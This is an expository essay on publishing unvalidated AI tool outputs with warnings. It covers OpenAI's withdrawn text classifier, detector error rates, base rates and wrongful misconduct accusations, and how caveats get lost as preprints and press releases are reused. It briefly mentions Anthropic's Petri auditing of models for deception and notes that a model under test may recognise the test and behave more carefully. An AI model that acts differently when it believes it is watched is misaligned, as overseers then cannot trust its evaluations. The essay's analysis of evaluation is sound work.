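# Publishing the outputs of immature internal AI tools with warnings attached

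## What is being published, and what a warning is meant to do

In January 2023 OpenAI put a free tool online that marked some text as "likely AI-written". In the announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), OpenAI described the tool as "not fully reliable", gave its error rates and asked people not to base decisions mainly on it. OpenAI had taken the tool down by July 20 because of its low accuracy.

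AI laboratories and the outside groups that evaluate their models have since made many releases of this sort. They publish provisional outputs, which are results released before anyone has checked them, or the tools that made them, well enough for the ways people may use them. Each output comes with a warning, meaning any statement that limits how far readers should rely on it.

There are decent reasons to publish early. OpenAI wanted feedback on whether an imperfect detector was useful, and a rough measurement may be the only one available when somebody has to make a decision. A publisher who attaches a warning usually thinks the output is useful but flawed, so the warning has to discourage some uses without discouraging others. This is hard to do, especially since the publisher usually does not know who the readers will be.

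### The tool and what comes out of it

OpenAI released a tool that later gave verdicts on essays the company had not chosen, so OpenAI could warn about them only in general terms. A laboratory that releases outputs instead of a tool has picked the cases itself, can look at each result before anyone else does, and can correct or withdraw a single bad one.

Some releases contain both a tool and its outputs. In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published Petri, a program in which one AI model holds simulated conversations with the model under test and another scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic also published scores for 14 leading models on 111 scenarios. It called the evaluation "both very provisional and extremely valuable", and named its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the lowest-risk model on the overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.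 Researchers who download Petri can read the transcripts and change the scoring, but someone who sees only the ranking can repeat it much more easily than the reasons for doubting it. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 onward, but outsiders cannot tell from this how often the scores are wrong.

The United States Geological Survey (USGS), which measures river flow, has separate notices for provisional data and provisional software. The software notice disclaims any warranty that the program works.

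It also matters why an output is doubtful. The tool may be immature, or it may be mature but used outside the range in which it has been tested. The McMaster Health Forum, a Canadian centre that supplies research evidence to health policymakers, told early users of its AI bot to lower their confidence because staff had not yet loaded all the sources, were still adjusting the rules and prompts, and had not fully explored how people should check the answers. These are problems of immaturity, and they should go away as the work proceeds.

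A river gauge that measures the height of the water illustrates the second problem. Hydrologists convert height to flow with a curve they have fitted to that site. When ice or a log jam backs the river up, the height rises although the flow has not, so the curve gives the wrong flow even though the gauge is working properly. Improving the gauge would not help much. A useful warning names the condition, such as ice, debris or weeds in the channel, so that readers can tell whether it holds today. OpenAI's classifier needed both kinds of warning because it was unfinished and was also especially weak on short passages, computer code and languages other than English.

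### Four kinds of output

A classifier assigns an individual case to a category. For example, it may label an essay as written by an AI, or a transcript as showing an agent cheating on its task. When the label is wrong, it often harms a particular person, who may have no way to prove the error.

An evaluation result, such as Petri's average scores, describes a whole model based on a sample of tests, so nobody can trace an error in it to one wrong case. Errors are more likely to come from the sample, which may be too small or too unlike real use, or from the model under test, which may recognise a test and behave more carefully than it otherwise would.

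Risk scores and ratings condense evidence and judgement into a number or a grade. Their errors are hard to detect, because a forecast of low risk can go uncontradicted for years whether or not it was a good forecast. Some ratings come with instructions for use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades evaluation studies as reasonable, proceed with caution or insufficient, and explains the middle grade as findings that are suggestive "but should not be taken at face value". A mark like this is a status label when it is attached to each output and records how far someone has checked that output.

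The last kind is the generated result, such as a mathematical proof or a report of a software bug, where the AI's product is itself the claim. A competent person can check such a result directly, but checking takes time, which is a problem when results arrive in bulk. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, with a notice that some of the findings without a computer-checked proof might contain errors, as Chen reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). Within a day the company had withdrawn three of them for errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That figure counts only the manuscripts withdrawn on the first day, so three in 722 is not an error rate.

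### Provisional and validated

The opposite of provisional is validated, a word that is easy to use too loosely because it has a clear meaning only for a stated use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, takes its definition of validation from an international quality standard, which defines it as objective evidence that a thing meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". In line with that definition, a validated output is one that somebody has tested for a stated use, on cases like those that use will involve, with known error rates.

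People who design exams reached this view long before AI laboratories needed it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) restates their doctrine that validity is a property of how a test's scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. The paper follows the psychometrician Michael Kane in treating validation as a chain of inferences. When an AI model takes a coding test, for example, the first inference runs from what the model did to its score, the second from these tasks to similar tasks, the third from there to real programming work, and the last from there to a decision, such as letting the model work freely on a company's software. Strong evidence for the first two inferences does not support the other two. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the same approach to machine-learning benchmarks: researchers should state the inference they intend,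 list the conditions under which it holds, and supply evidence of how far those conditions are met. Any uncertainty about the supporting assumptions carries over to the conclusion.

A set of results from August 2026 shows how the same output can be fit for one use and unfit for another. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to open problems, and the company's model wrote out each argument in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The check establishes that each theorem is true, so a mathematician can build on it, but it doesn't show a prize committee whose idea it was. The novelty of the results was still a provisional claim. OpenAI's first announcement had described the problems as having seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but Scientific American reported that experts found two of the most exciting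 results used ideas from the recent literature without proper citation.

Government statisticians have worked out how to handle provisional data. USGS's *Provisional Data Statement* explains that early river data meet a need for timely science, and calls for care in decisions that involve personal or public safety or business with large sums at stake. Under USGS's *Provisional Data Disclaimer*, the data remain provisional, and nobody may cite them, until the agency has reviewed and approved them, which it typically does about every 90 days.

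In Britain the label is "official statistics in development" (until September 2023, "experimental statistics"). The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Guidance on producing official statistics in development* (2023) treats the label as temporary and asks that each release open with a description of its methods and quality and include a published development plan. At the review, the producer can drop the label, stop publishing the figures, or keep developing them under it, according to the regulator's *Official Statistics in Development*. Figures in development must still be a meaningful representation of their subject and good enough to use, so a producer cannot use the label to justify publishing figures it has no confidence in.

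### What a warning has to get through

Safety researchers have studied warnings on machines and chemicals for decades, and their account of how warnings fail applies fairly well to warnings on AI outputs. In *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, Conzola and Wogalter (2001) arranged this research as a sequence of stages, any of which can stop the process. A source sends a message through a channel, and the receiver's attention has to switch to it and stay there long enough to take it in. The remaining stages are comprehension, beliefs and attitudes, motivation, and behaviour.

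Their sequence ends with the worker at the machine. A published output has further readers, who get it from the first one, so the sequence needs another step. An observer could check whether the reader notices the warning, understands it, judges it relevant to the case in hand, acts on it, and passes it on with the output. Using a provisional output as if it were validated looks different depending on which step fails.

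| Step | Use as if validated | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | The reader takes the output and never sees the warning | The reader cannot recall any warning |
| Understood | The reader sees the warning but mistakes the limit, taking "may contain errors" to mean "almost always right" | The reader recalls the warning and misstates it |
| Judged relevant | The reader grasps the limit and thinks it concerns other people's cases | The reader states the limit correctly and claims an exemption |
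| Acted on | The reader accepts that the limit applies and decides as before | Decisions match those of people who saw no warning |
| Passed on | The reader respects the limit, then hands the output on without it | A later article, table or database carries the output alone |

Bigger type might help a reader who fails at the top of the table but would do little for one who fails in the middle. For the same reason, a survey in which most people remember a warning shows only that they noticed it. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), which reports a small exploratory survey of 52 people, describes a respondent who thought a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and trusted the information more as a result. That person had read the warning and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. One respondent is enough to show that this can happen, but not how often.

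A warning should produce appropriate reliance, in which people accept outputs that are right and reject those that are wrong. A warning that made readers reject every output would eliminate over-reliance, which is accepting wrong outputs, but it would also make the release pointless. Measuring only whether trust went down does not distinguish appropriate reliance from this blanket distrust.

The publisher has least control over the last step. Fortune (2023) opened its report on OpenAI's classifier by presenting it as a tool that could help teachers find out who had written the homework. Readers did get the warning from Jan Leike, then head of OpenAI's alignment team, that nobody should rely on the tool alone, but it came after the claim it was meant to limit. Journalists do not always bury or drop the caveat. The Decoder, reporting on Petri, told its readers that the metrics were preliminary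 and that the abilities of the AI auditors and judges limited the results. Databases may preserve caveats less well than journalists do, since a column of scores often has no room for a sentence. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) raises the general problem that a sound argument for one use of a score does not guarantee that the original limits will still constrain its use once the score enters papers, platforms and registries.

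### The basic error measures

A warning can be only as exact as the publisher's knowledge of the tool's errors, and a few measures provide most of that knowledge. In an invented example, a laboratory has a tool that flags transcripts in which a coding agent cheated. It runs the tool on 1,000 transcripts, and people then read all of them to determine whether the agent cheated.

| | Agent cheated | Agent did not cheat | Total |
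|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged it | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Tool did not flag it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of transcripts examined that involve cheating, 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The false positive rate is the share of honest transcripts that the tool wrongly flags, 95 of 950, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, 40 of 135, or about 30%. People often confuse the last two and expect a tool with a 10% false positive rate to be right about nine flags in ten. Here it is wrong about seven in ten, because there are so many more honest transcripts than cheating ones that the 95 it wrongly flags outnumber the 40 cheats it catches.

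If cheating were more common, a larger share of the tool's flags would be correct. With 500 cheats among 1,000 transcripts and the same error rates, it would raise 450 flags, of which 400 would be correct, a positive predictive value of 89%. If a laboratory published that figure after testing on such a set, it would be reporting its test accurately but would mislead anyone whose transcripts contain cheating as rarely as those in the table. This is why NIST wants accuracy figures to come with test sets that represent the conditions of expected use.

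The table also shows that the tool is quite good for choosing what to read first, since a reviewer who opens the 135 flagged transcripts instead of all 1,000 finds 40 of the 50 cheats. It is a poor measure of how often the agent cheats, because it flags 13.5% of transcripts when the true rate is 5%. A single flag is also not enough evidence to accuse an agent's user or its maker.

A tool is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the tool attached "90% sure" to each of its 135 flags, about 122 would have to be correct for it to be well calibrated, but only 40 are. A tool that is well calibrated on familiar material may also be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar material. OpenAI cautioned that classifiers built on neural networks are poorly calibrated outside their training data and can be extremely confident in a wrong answer.

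A confidence interval shows how much a figure might be affected by chance in sampling. Over many repeated samples, a method for computing 95% intervals should produce ranges that contain the true value about 95% of the time. The tool caught 40 of 50 cheats, or 80%, but because 50 is a small sample, the interval runs from roughly 67% to 89%. The false positive rate is based on 950 transcripts, so its interval is narrower, about 8% to 12%.

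A score's 95% interval covers only random variation. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an updated release of the auditing tool, gives these intervals for each model's average scores and says the scores are meaningful mainly in comparison with one another. Their absolute level depends on what proportion of the 181 scenarios could provoke the behaviour at all, which Anthropic calls "largely arbitrary". Running the same scenarios ten times would probably narrow the intervals, but the absolute level would be just as arbitrary.

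## Measuring a classifier's errors before its verdicts are published

A laboratory can measure most of a classifier's errors before anyone outside uses it. The laboratory needs test cases that resemble the ones users will bring, with a known correct answer for each. It counts how often the classifier flags something it should have left alone and how often it misses something it should have flagged, separately for different groups of users and lengths of input. The laboratory can then work out how likely a flag is to be correct when a user receives one.

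Detectors of AI-written text are a useful case, because researchers have tested them repeatedly and universities have acted on their verdicts.

### OpenAI's text classifier

OpenAI launched its classifier on January 31, 2023, two months after ChatGPT, while schools were still deciding whether to block the chatbot. The tool was a language model fine-tuned on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic. It scored each text between 0 and 1 and converted the score into one of five verdicts. To keep false positives low, OpenAI reserved "likely AI-written" for the highest scores. On a "challenge set" of English texts, 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones received that verdict.

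The Decoder reported the shares of test texts that received each verdict. The last column below, calculated from those shares, gives the chance that a text with each verdict is AI-written, assuming one in ten of all texts is.

| Verdict | Score | Human texts | AI texts | Chance the text is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | below 0.1 | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Unlikely | 0.1 to 0.45 | 15% | 10% | 7% |
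| Unclear | 0.45 to 0.9 | 50% | 34% | 7% |
| Possibly | 0.9 to 0.98 | 21% | 28% | 13% |
| Likely | above 0.98 | 9% | 26% | 24% |

The labels were stronger than the evidence behind them. "Unlikely" and "unclear" gave readers the same information, and "possibly" raised the chance that an essay was AI-written only from 10% to 13%. At this base rate, about three in four essays labelled "likely AI-written" were not, although teachers would expect most of them to be, as Tarran (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI's text classifier won't calm fears about AI-written homework*.

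The test material was also a poor match for homework. The human texts came from Wikipedia, a 2019 collection of web pages, and demonstrations people wrote to train an earlier OpenAI model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI cautioned that these texts might not represent all human writing. The 9% therefore did not measure how often the tool would flag a student.

OpenAI had warned against using the classifier as "a primary decision-making tool", and Lama Ahmad, a policy researcher at the company, said teachers needed to be "really careful" about using it to decide whether a student had been dishonest (Kelly, *ChatGPT creator pulls AI detection tool due to 'low rate of accuracy'*). Some people planned around the tool anyway. On launch day, a school technology specialist in Maryland expected districts like his to unblock ChatGPT, especially once OpenAI's detection service was in place (O'Brien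 and Gecker, 2023, *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*).

Users soon found mistakes. According to a VentureBeat report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, the tool attributed *Macbeth* to an AI. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, suspected that OpenAI had not trained it on English that old.

OpenAI withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, because of its low accuracy. It gave no new error figures and said it was researching better ways to establish where a text came from. It is unclear whether the company had found the tool less accurate than its tests suggested or had decided that the rates it published in January were too poor to keep it online. The Decoder's *OpenAI discontinues its AI text detector due to lack of accuracy* noted that the low accuracy had been known all along.

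### What one flag means to a teacher

The 9% is a false positive rate, and a teacher looking at a flagged essay needs the positive predictive value instead. That depends on the base rate of AI use, which OpenAI could not know. For 10,000 essays, OpenAI's two rates give these results:

| AI-written essays | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52 of 200 AI essays | 882 of 9,800 human essays | 52 of 934, or 6% |
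| 10% | 260 of 1,000 | 810 of 9,000 | 260 of 1,070, or 24% |
| 50% | 1,300 of 5,000 | 450 of 5,000 | 1,300 of 1,750, or 74% |

The tool's error rates are the same in every row. It is about 2.9 times (26/9) as likely to flag an AI-written essay as a human-written one, so a flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by 2.9, whatever the odds were before. If they were 1 to 9, they become 2.9 to 9, which is a 24% probability.

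Tarran did this calculation while the classifier was still online, using a poll of Stanford students. About 5% had submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, and at that base rate a flag would be right 13% of the time. For a flag to be right 80% of the time, at least 58% of homework would have to be AI-written. Tarran also quoted the statistician Robert Matthews, who objected to judging a student by the habits of the class. Matthews argued that a teacher should consider how likely this student was to use ChatGPT for this assignment, and would already have to be fairly convinced that the student had used it before a flag could be decisive.

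A much better detector has the same problem when AI use is rare. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a hypothetical tool that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If 1% of essays are AI-written, only 16% of the tool's flags are correct.

As with the cheating transcripts, the share of essays flagged is a poor estimate of the share that are AI-written, but someone who knows the tool's detection rate and false positive rate can correct it by subtracting the false positive rate from the share flagged, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false positive rate. If 10% of essays were AI-written, OpenAI's tool would flag 10.7% of all essays, and (10.7 − 9) / (26 − 9) gives 10%.

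Detectors that display a percentage can also confuse readers. "98% AI-generated" might be a probability, an estimate of how much of the text is AI-like, or a rescaled score, as Schnell notes. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* explained that Turnitin's detector flags sentences only when their scores reach a 98% threshold. It then told students that if the tool marked 40% of a text as AI-generated, "it is 98% confident that is the case". But the threshold is a cut-off on the tool's own scale, and it can be read as a probability only if somebody has calibrated the scores on writing with a similar share of AI text. A publisher can prevent this mistake by stating next to the score what it measures, and by giving the share of flags that are correct at several plausible base rates.

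### Choosing the test cases

Writing from before ChatGPT is good for measuring false positives, since almost none of it can be AI-written. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to one American master's programme. About half of the admissions cycles came before ChatGPT could have had much effect. The researchers ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on the essays from those early cycles. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of applicants and Pangram 0.3%. The rates per essay are lower, because each applicant submitted several essays and was counted as flagged if any one of them was.

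Those figures apply only to the strictest verdicts. When Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. A publisher therefore has to measure the error rate of whichever verdicts its users will act on.

In 2025 GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants. If its early error rate still held, at most 0.8 of those 56 percentage points were false flags, so more than 98% of the flagged applicants had submitted AI-written essays. In a programme where the tool flagged only 2% of applicants, up to 40% of the flags could be wrong at that error rate.

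Testing a detector on old essays doesn't show how it treats people who write their own work and ask an AI to polish it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015. They then had an AI model improve the prose of those abstracts and of a more recent set. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited older abstracts and 80% of the edited recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The instructions to the model went beyond correcting grammar, so these figures may overstate what happens after proofreading. The wording came partly from an AI, but the ideas did not, and some institutions allow such help. Whether these flags are errors therefore depends on what a flag is supposed to mean, which the publisher has to decide before the test.

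Error rates for particular groups can be far from the average. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers and found an average false positive rate of 61.3%. Several early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and people writing in a second language often choose predictable words. When the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average share flagged fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI writing.

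Isley and colleagues found no such gap for international applicants with the newer commercial tools. However, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT and found false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Professional human editing lowered the rate for one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised it for another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6%. Because the rates vary this much, a publisher cannot use another tool's result to estimate how often its own tool will wrongly flag non-native writers.

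Flag rates can also vary by subject. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of theology abstracts. These are not false positive rates, since theologians may use AI more, but a publisher who saw such a gap would need to explain it before releasing the tool to a whole university.

Short texts give a detector less evidence. OpenAI called its classifier "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters, and the tool required at least 150 words, as Tangermann noted in Futurism. That minimum applies even to users who skip the warning. Commercial detectors are still less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business.

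The publisher also chooses the score above which a text is flagged. Raising this threshold protects human writers but lets more AI text through. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that the institution using a detector first set a "policy cap", such as a false positive rate of at most 0.5%, then adjust each tool to meet the cap and compare how much AI text each still catches. The institution that will be making the accusations thus decides how many false ones are tolerable.

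### When a test finds no errors

Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words each. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, and Originality.ai flagged 19. Pangram and GPTZero may still flag other human writing.

If a tool's true false positive rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without an error, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 495 passages, the limit is 0.6%. Turnitin's customers checked 65 million essays in three months of 2023. If humans had written all of them, a detector with a 0.6% false positive rate would have wrongly flagged 390,000.

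The upper limit on the error rate is higher for subgroups because they contain fewer cases. It is 1.8% for each genre in Epoch AI's sample, which had 165 human passages per genre, and 4% for the 74 theology abstracts in Karr and colleagues' older sample. To support a claim of less than 0.1%, a publisher would need about 3,000 cases without an error. The cases must also be independent, but Epoch AI took five passages from each of 99 authors. If a detector tends to misjudge all of an author's work or none of it, the effective sample size is closer to 99 and the upper limit closer to 3%.

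A larger sample does not help if the cases are too easy. The human passages in Epoch AI's test were by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, so the result is weak evidence about first-year students. The detectors missed at most 2 of 297 passages that models had written from a simple prompt. When Epoch AI showed the models five passages by a real author and asked for the same style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages, and 24% to 29% in scientific writing. A laboratory that had tested only simple prompts could truthfully have reported catching at least 99% of AI text.

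People can also try to evade detection with "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to disguise it. Karr and colleagues found that more than 96% of AI rewrites escaped Pangram and GPTZero after being run through one humanizer, Undetectable AI. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against another, StealthGPT. A publisher who tests one evasion method should name it, because the result may not hold for others.

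Some errors would remain however much work went into the tool. Schnell shows that when human and AI texts are equally common, even the best possible detector has an average error of at least ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of writing, which is 1 if no text could come from both sources and 0 if the two are indistinguishable. OpenAI gave the example of a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it. A warning that attributes every error to the tool's immaturity would be wrong about cases like this.

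### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

The best commercial detectors are now much more accurate than OpenAI's was, at least on text that is wholly human or wholly AI-written.

| Study | Human writing tested | Human writing flagged | AI writing missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages from before 2020, in six genres | Close to zero for Pangram | Close to zero for Pangram |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays from before ChatGPT | 0.3% of applicants for Pangram, 0.8% for GPTZero | Not measurable |
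| Epoch AI | 495 passages by established authors | None for Pangram and GPTZero, 4% for Originality.ai | 0% to 1% from simple prompts, 10% to 18% in imitated styles |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015 | None for Pangram and GPTZero | About 3% of newly generated abstracts for Pangram, 15% for GPTZero |
| Park and colleagues | Manuscripts by non-native speakers, 2018 to 2022 | 0% to 100% across 13 public tools | Not compared here |

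The free tools are much less reliable. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on Jabarian and Imas's study, reports that open-source tools wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text. Even the leading tools disagree on real documents. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared them on 1,000 news articles. Of the 500 that Pangram had labelled AI-written, GPTZero labelled 108 human-written. Nobody knew whether a person or an AI had written those articles, so the comparison cannot show which tool was wrong.

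Advertised accuracy is a poor substitute for tests like these. Workado promoted its AI Content Detector as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that the company had trained the model to classify only academic writing, and that independent testing found it 53% accurate on general content. The FTC's final order, dated August 28, 2025 according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, bars Workado from claiming that a detector works unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and requires it to keep that evidence.

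### Verdicts used as evidence of misconduct

The documented cases in which universities treated a score as proof involve other companies' detectors, mostly Turnitin's. Turnitin warns that its detector "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions against a student", as the ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* reported. In 2023 the company acknowledged wrongly flagging 4% of human-written sentences. At that rate, a human-written essay of 50 sentences would have two wrongly flagged on average.

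Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them over AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). Emails and other documents indicated that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she applied for jobs, and she believes this is partly why she missed out on a graduate position.

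The university called the figures "substantially overstated". It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any case in which the detector was the only evidence. That quarter is not a false positive rate, because some referrals had nothing to do with AI and a dismissal may only mean that the evidence was weak. But students whose cases were dismissed after investigation still had to go through one. The university stopped using the detector in March 2025, more than a year after learning of problems with it.

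*It is too easy to falsely accuse a student of using AI* (Sokol, 2023) describes a first-year student in London who was found guilty of using ChatGPT solely because of a Turnitin report. The University of Melbourne requires staff to consider other evidence before they report a student, but interviews by its student magazine, Farrago, suggested that staff often fail to distinguish a flag from evidence. Digital Trends reported another 2023 case in which an instructor pasted essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT is not a detector, and it readily answers yes about text it did not write.

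There is no documented case of a school or university punishing a student based on a verdict from OpenAI's classifier. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 466* covers the classifier and two other tools, and its editors note that the reports mainly describe public tests and foreseeable harms rather than a disciplinary case. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody misused the classifier, since a teacher could paste an essay into a free web page and leave no record.

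## How preliminary findings are reused in science and the press

A scientific finding leaves behind a paper, often a press release, and dated news stories, which researchers can compare to see where a caveat was omitted. There may be no such record when a teacher pastes an essay into a detector.

Much of this work concerns one kind of provisional output, the preprint, which is a paper that scientists make public before independent researchers review it for a journal. According to *Reporting preprints in the media during the COVID-19 pandemic* (van Schalkwyk and Dudek, 2022), preprints appear on average 14 months before journal articles, and 41% eventually reach a peer-reviewed journal.

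### Caveats in the preprint itself

Many preprints contain no caveat for a journalist to pass on. *Caution, Preprint!* (Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, 2022) reports a June 2020 check of 200 recent manuscripts on two preprint servers popular with psychologists and social scientists. Only 27.5% contained a statement that they were preprints, and 15.5% a statement that they had not been peer reviewed. None contained an explanation that peer review is a check on quality. The researchers who posted them were presumably writing for colleagues, who know what a preprint server is, but anyone can read these servers.

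Researchers judging a preprint want more than a warning label. For *Credibility of preprints* (2020), Soderberg, Errington and Nosek surveyed 3,759 researchers in spring 2019 about 19 kinds of information that might help them judge a preprint. A majority rated eight of these very or extremely important. Apart from conflicts of interest, these eight concerned either openness, such as links to the data and the analysis plan, or independent checks, such as whether another group had been able to reproduce the results. Respondents cared much less about anonymous comments and simple endorsements. When the team inspected eight preprint services that September, none displayed more than 7 of the 19 items, and the most valued items were especially scarce.

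The respondents were volunteers, about 70% of them favoured preprints, and scientists may not judge papers the way they say they do. But their answers can still guide publishers. A laboratory releasing a classifier's results could link to its test cases and name any outside group that has rerun them, which would help an expert reader more than another warning.

### From press release to news story

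Most of the evidence on press releases comes from health research and from one group at Cardiff University. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) compared 996 press releases from British universities and leading journals with 1,250 news stories based on them. It checked whether releases about studies that had found only a correlation, for example between vitamin D levels and bowel cancer, cautioned that the study could not show that one causes the other. Only 62 of 428 relevant releases (14%) included this caveat.

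When the press release had a caveat about cause, 46% of the resulting stories had one too, compared with 10% when it did not. Journalists often left out a caveat that the release included, but for most stories without one, the press office had already left it out. Among press releases about correlational studies, 21% of those from journals and 33% of those from universities made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. Of the stories based on overstated journal releases, 80% also overstated the finding, compared with 26% of those based on other journal releases.

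These are correlations too, so the group ran a randomised trial. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) worked with nine British press offices, which sent them 312 releases shortly before publication. For about half the releases, chosen at random, the researchers proposed adding a sentence on whether the study could establish cause and effect. The press offices could refuse, and did in about 40% of the cases where the sentence was missing. Some releases in the comparison group already had caveats that their writers had added unprompted.

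The two groups of releases therefore differed less than planned. About 15% of stories in the group with the proposed sentence contained a caveat about cause, against 10% in the other, a gap that chance could explain. When the releases are sorted by what they actually contained, only 20% of stories included the caveat if the release did, and under 1% if it did not. This comparison is not randomised, and press offices that include caveats may differ in other ways. Still, a reporter working from a release is unlikely to add a caveat that the release lacks.

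Adams and colleagues found no sign that caveats in press releases reduce news coverage. In their study, 53% of releases in the group with proposed caveats got into the news, compared with 56% of the rest. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, gave people short science stories with and without a closing caveat, such as a line saying that the scientists wanted more research before generalising. Across three experiments, readers thought the researchers more cautious when the caveat was there, and found the stories just as interesting and easy to follow. In a fourth experiment, journalism students in a mock newsroom chose which releases to publish, and caveats made no difference to their choices.

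There is contrary evidence from social media. Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, used a language model to score the uncertainty of more than two million Twitter posts about research findings. Users shared the more uncertain posts less often, and the result held in an experiment where the researchers varied the wording. Both sets of results can be right, since people can find a story interesting without sharing it. If so, a careful release can get press coverage and interest readers, but the versions shared most widely afterwards are those that leave out the uncertainty.

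### Preprints in COVID-19 news

Reporters had mostly avoided preprints before the pandemic, but began to use them during it. The communication researcher Alice Fleerackers and her colleagues studied 457 news articles from 15 outlets that cited COVID-19 preprints in the early months of the pandemic. Almost half gave no indication that the research was uncertain, according to The Publication Plan (2021). The rest usually gave only one, typically that the study had not been peer reviewed. Over 90% of the articles linked to a preprint, according to a summary from the University of Washington (2021). Readers can follow a link to the source, but if the source resembles the manuscripts that Wingen and colleagues examined, they may still not learn that it is unreviewed.

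South African coverage was weaker. Van Schalkwyk and Dudek read every locally written article in four online outlets that mentioned a preprint between January and July 2020. They found 80 articles, which mentioned preprints 114 times.

| How the article described the preprint | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear statement that the findings were provisional | 6 | 5% |
| A hint, such as "preliminary findings" | 12 | 11% |
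| "Preprint" or "not peer reviewed", without explanation | 27 | 24% |
| Misunderstanding of what a preprint is | 2 | 2% |
| Nothing | 67 | 59% |

The same authors report that only about 28% of articles in Brazil failed to mention that the findings awaited scientific evaluation. The studies used different coding schemes, so the ranking of countries may not mean much. In South Africa, at least, a clear explanation was rare, even though several organisations had asked journalists for one in published guidelines.

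*Making science public*, a review of how journalists use openly available research, cites work in which the five most covered COVID-19 papers were all peer reviewed, so it is easy to exaggerate how much of the news rested on preprints. Fiscutean and Rosu found that general-interest outlets used more language of uncertainty early in the pandemic, but returned to their earlier level by the time the pandemic was declared over. Specialist science outlets kept using more of it. A publisher of preliminary findings therefore probably can't rely on general reporters to keep conveying uncertainty.

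### What readers take "preprint" to mean

Readers may not understand the label "preprint" even when a news story keeps it. In *Public understanding of preprints*, Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,702 answers about what the word means in a science news article. The answers came from American adults and students who had just read a story about a COVID-19 preprint. A definition counted as accurate even if it mentioned only one of three things: that the paper is unreviewed, that it is publicly available, or that no journal has published it yet. By that standard, 9.7% of the general public and 27.8% of students were right. Including everyone who described the evidence as preliminary, the totals were 16.7% and 43.1%.

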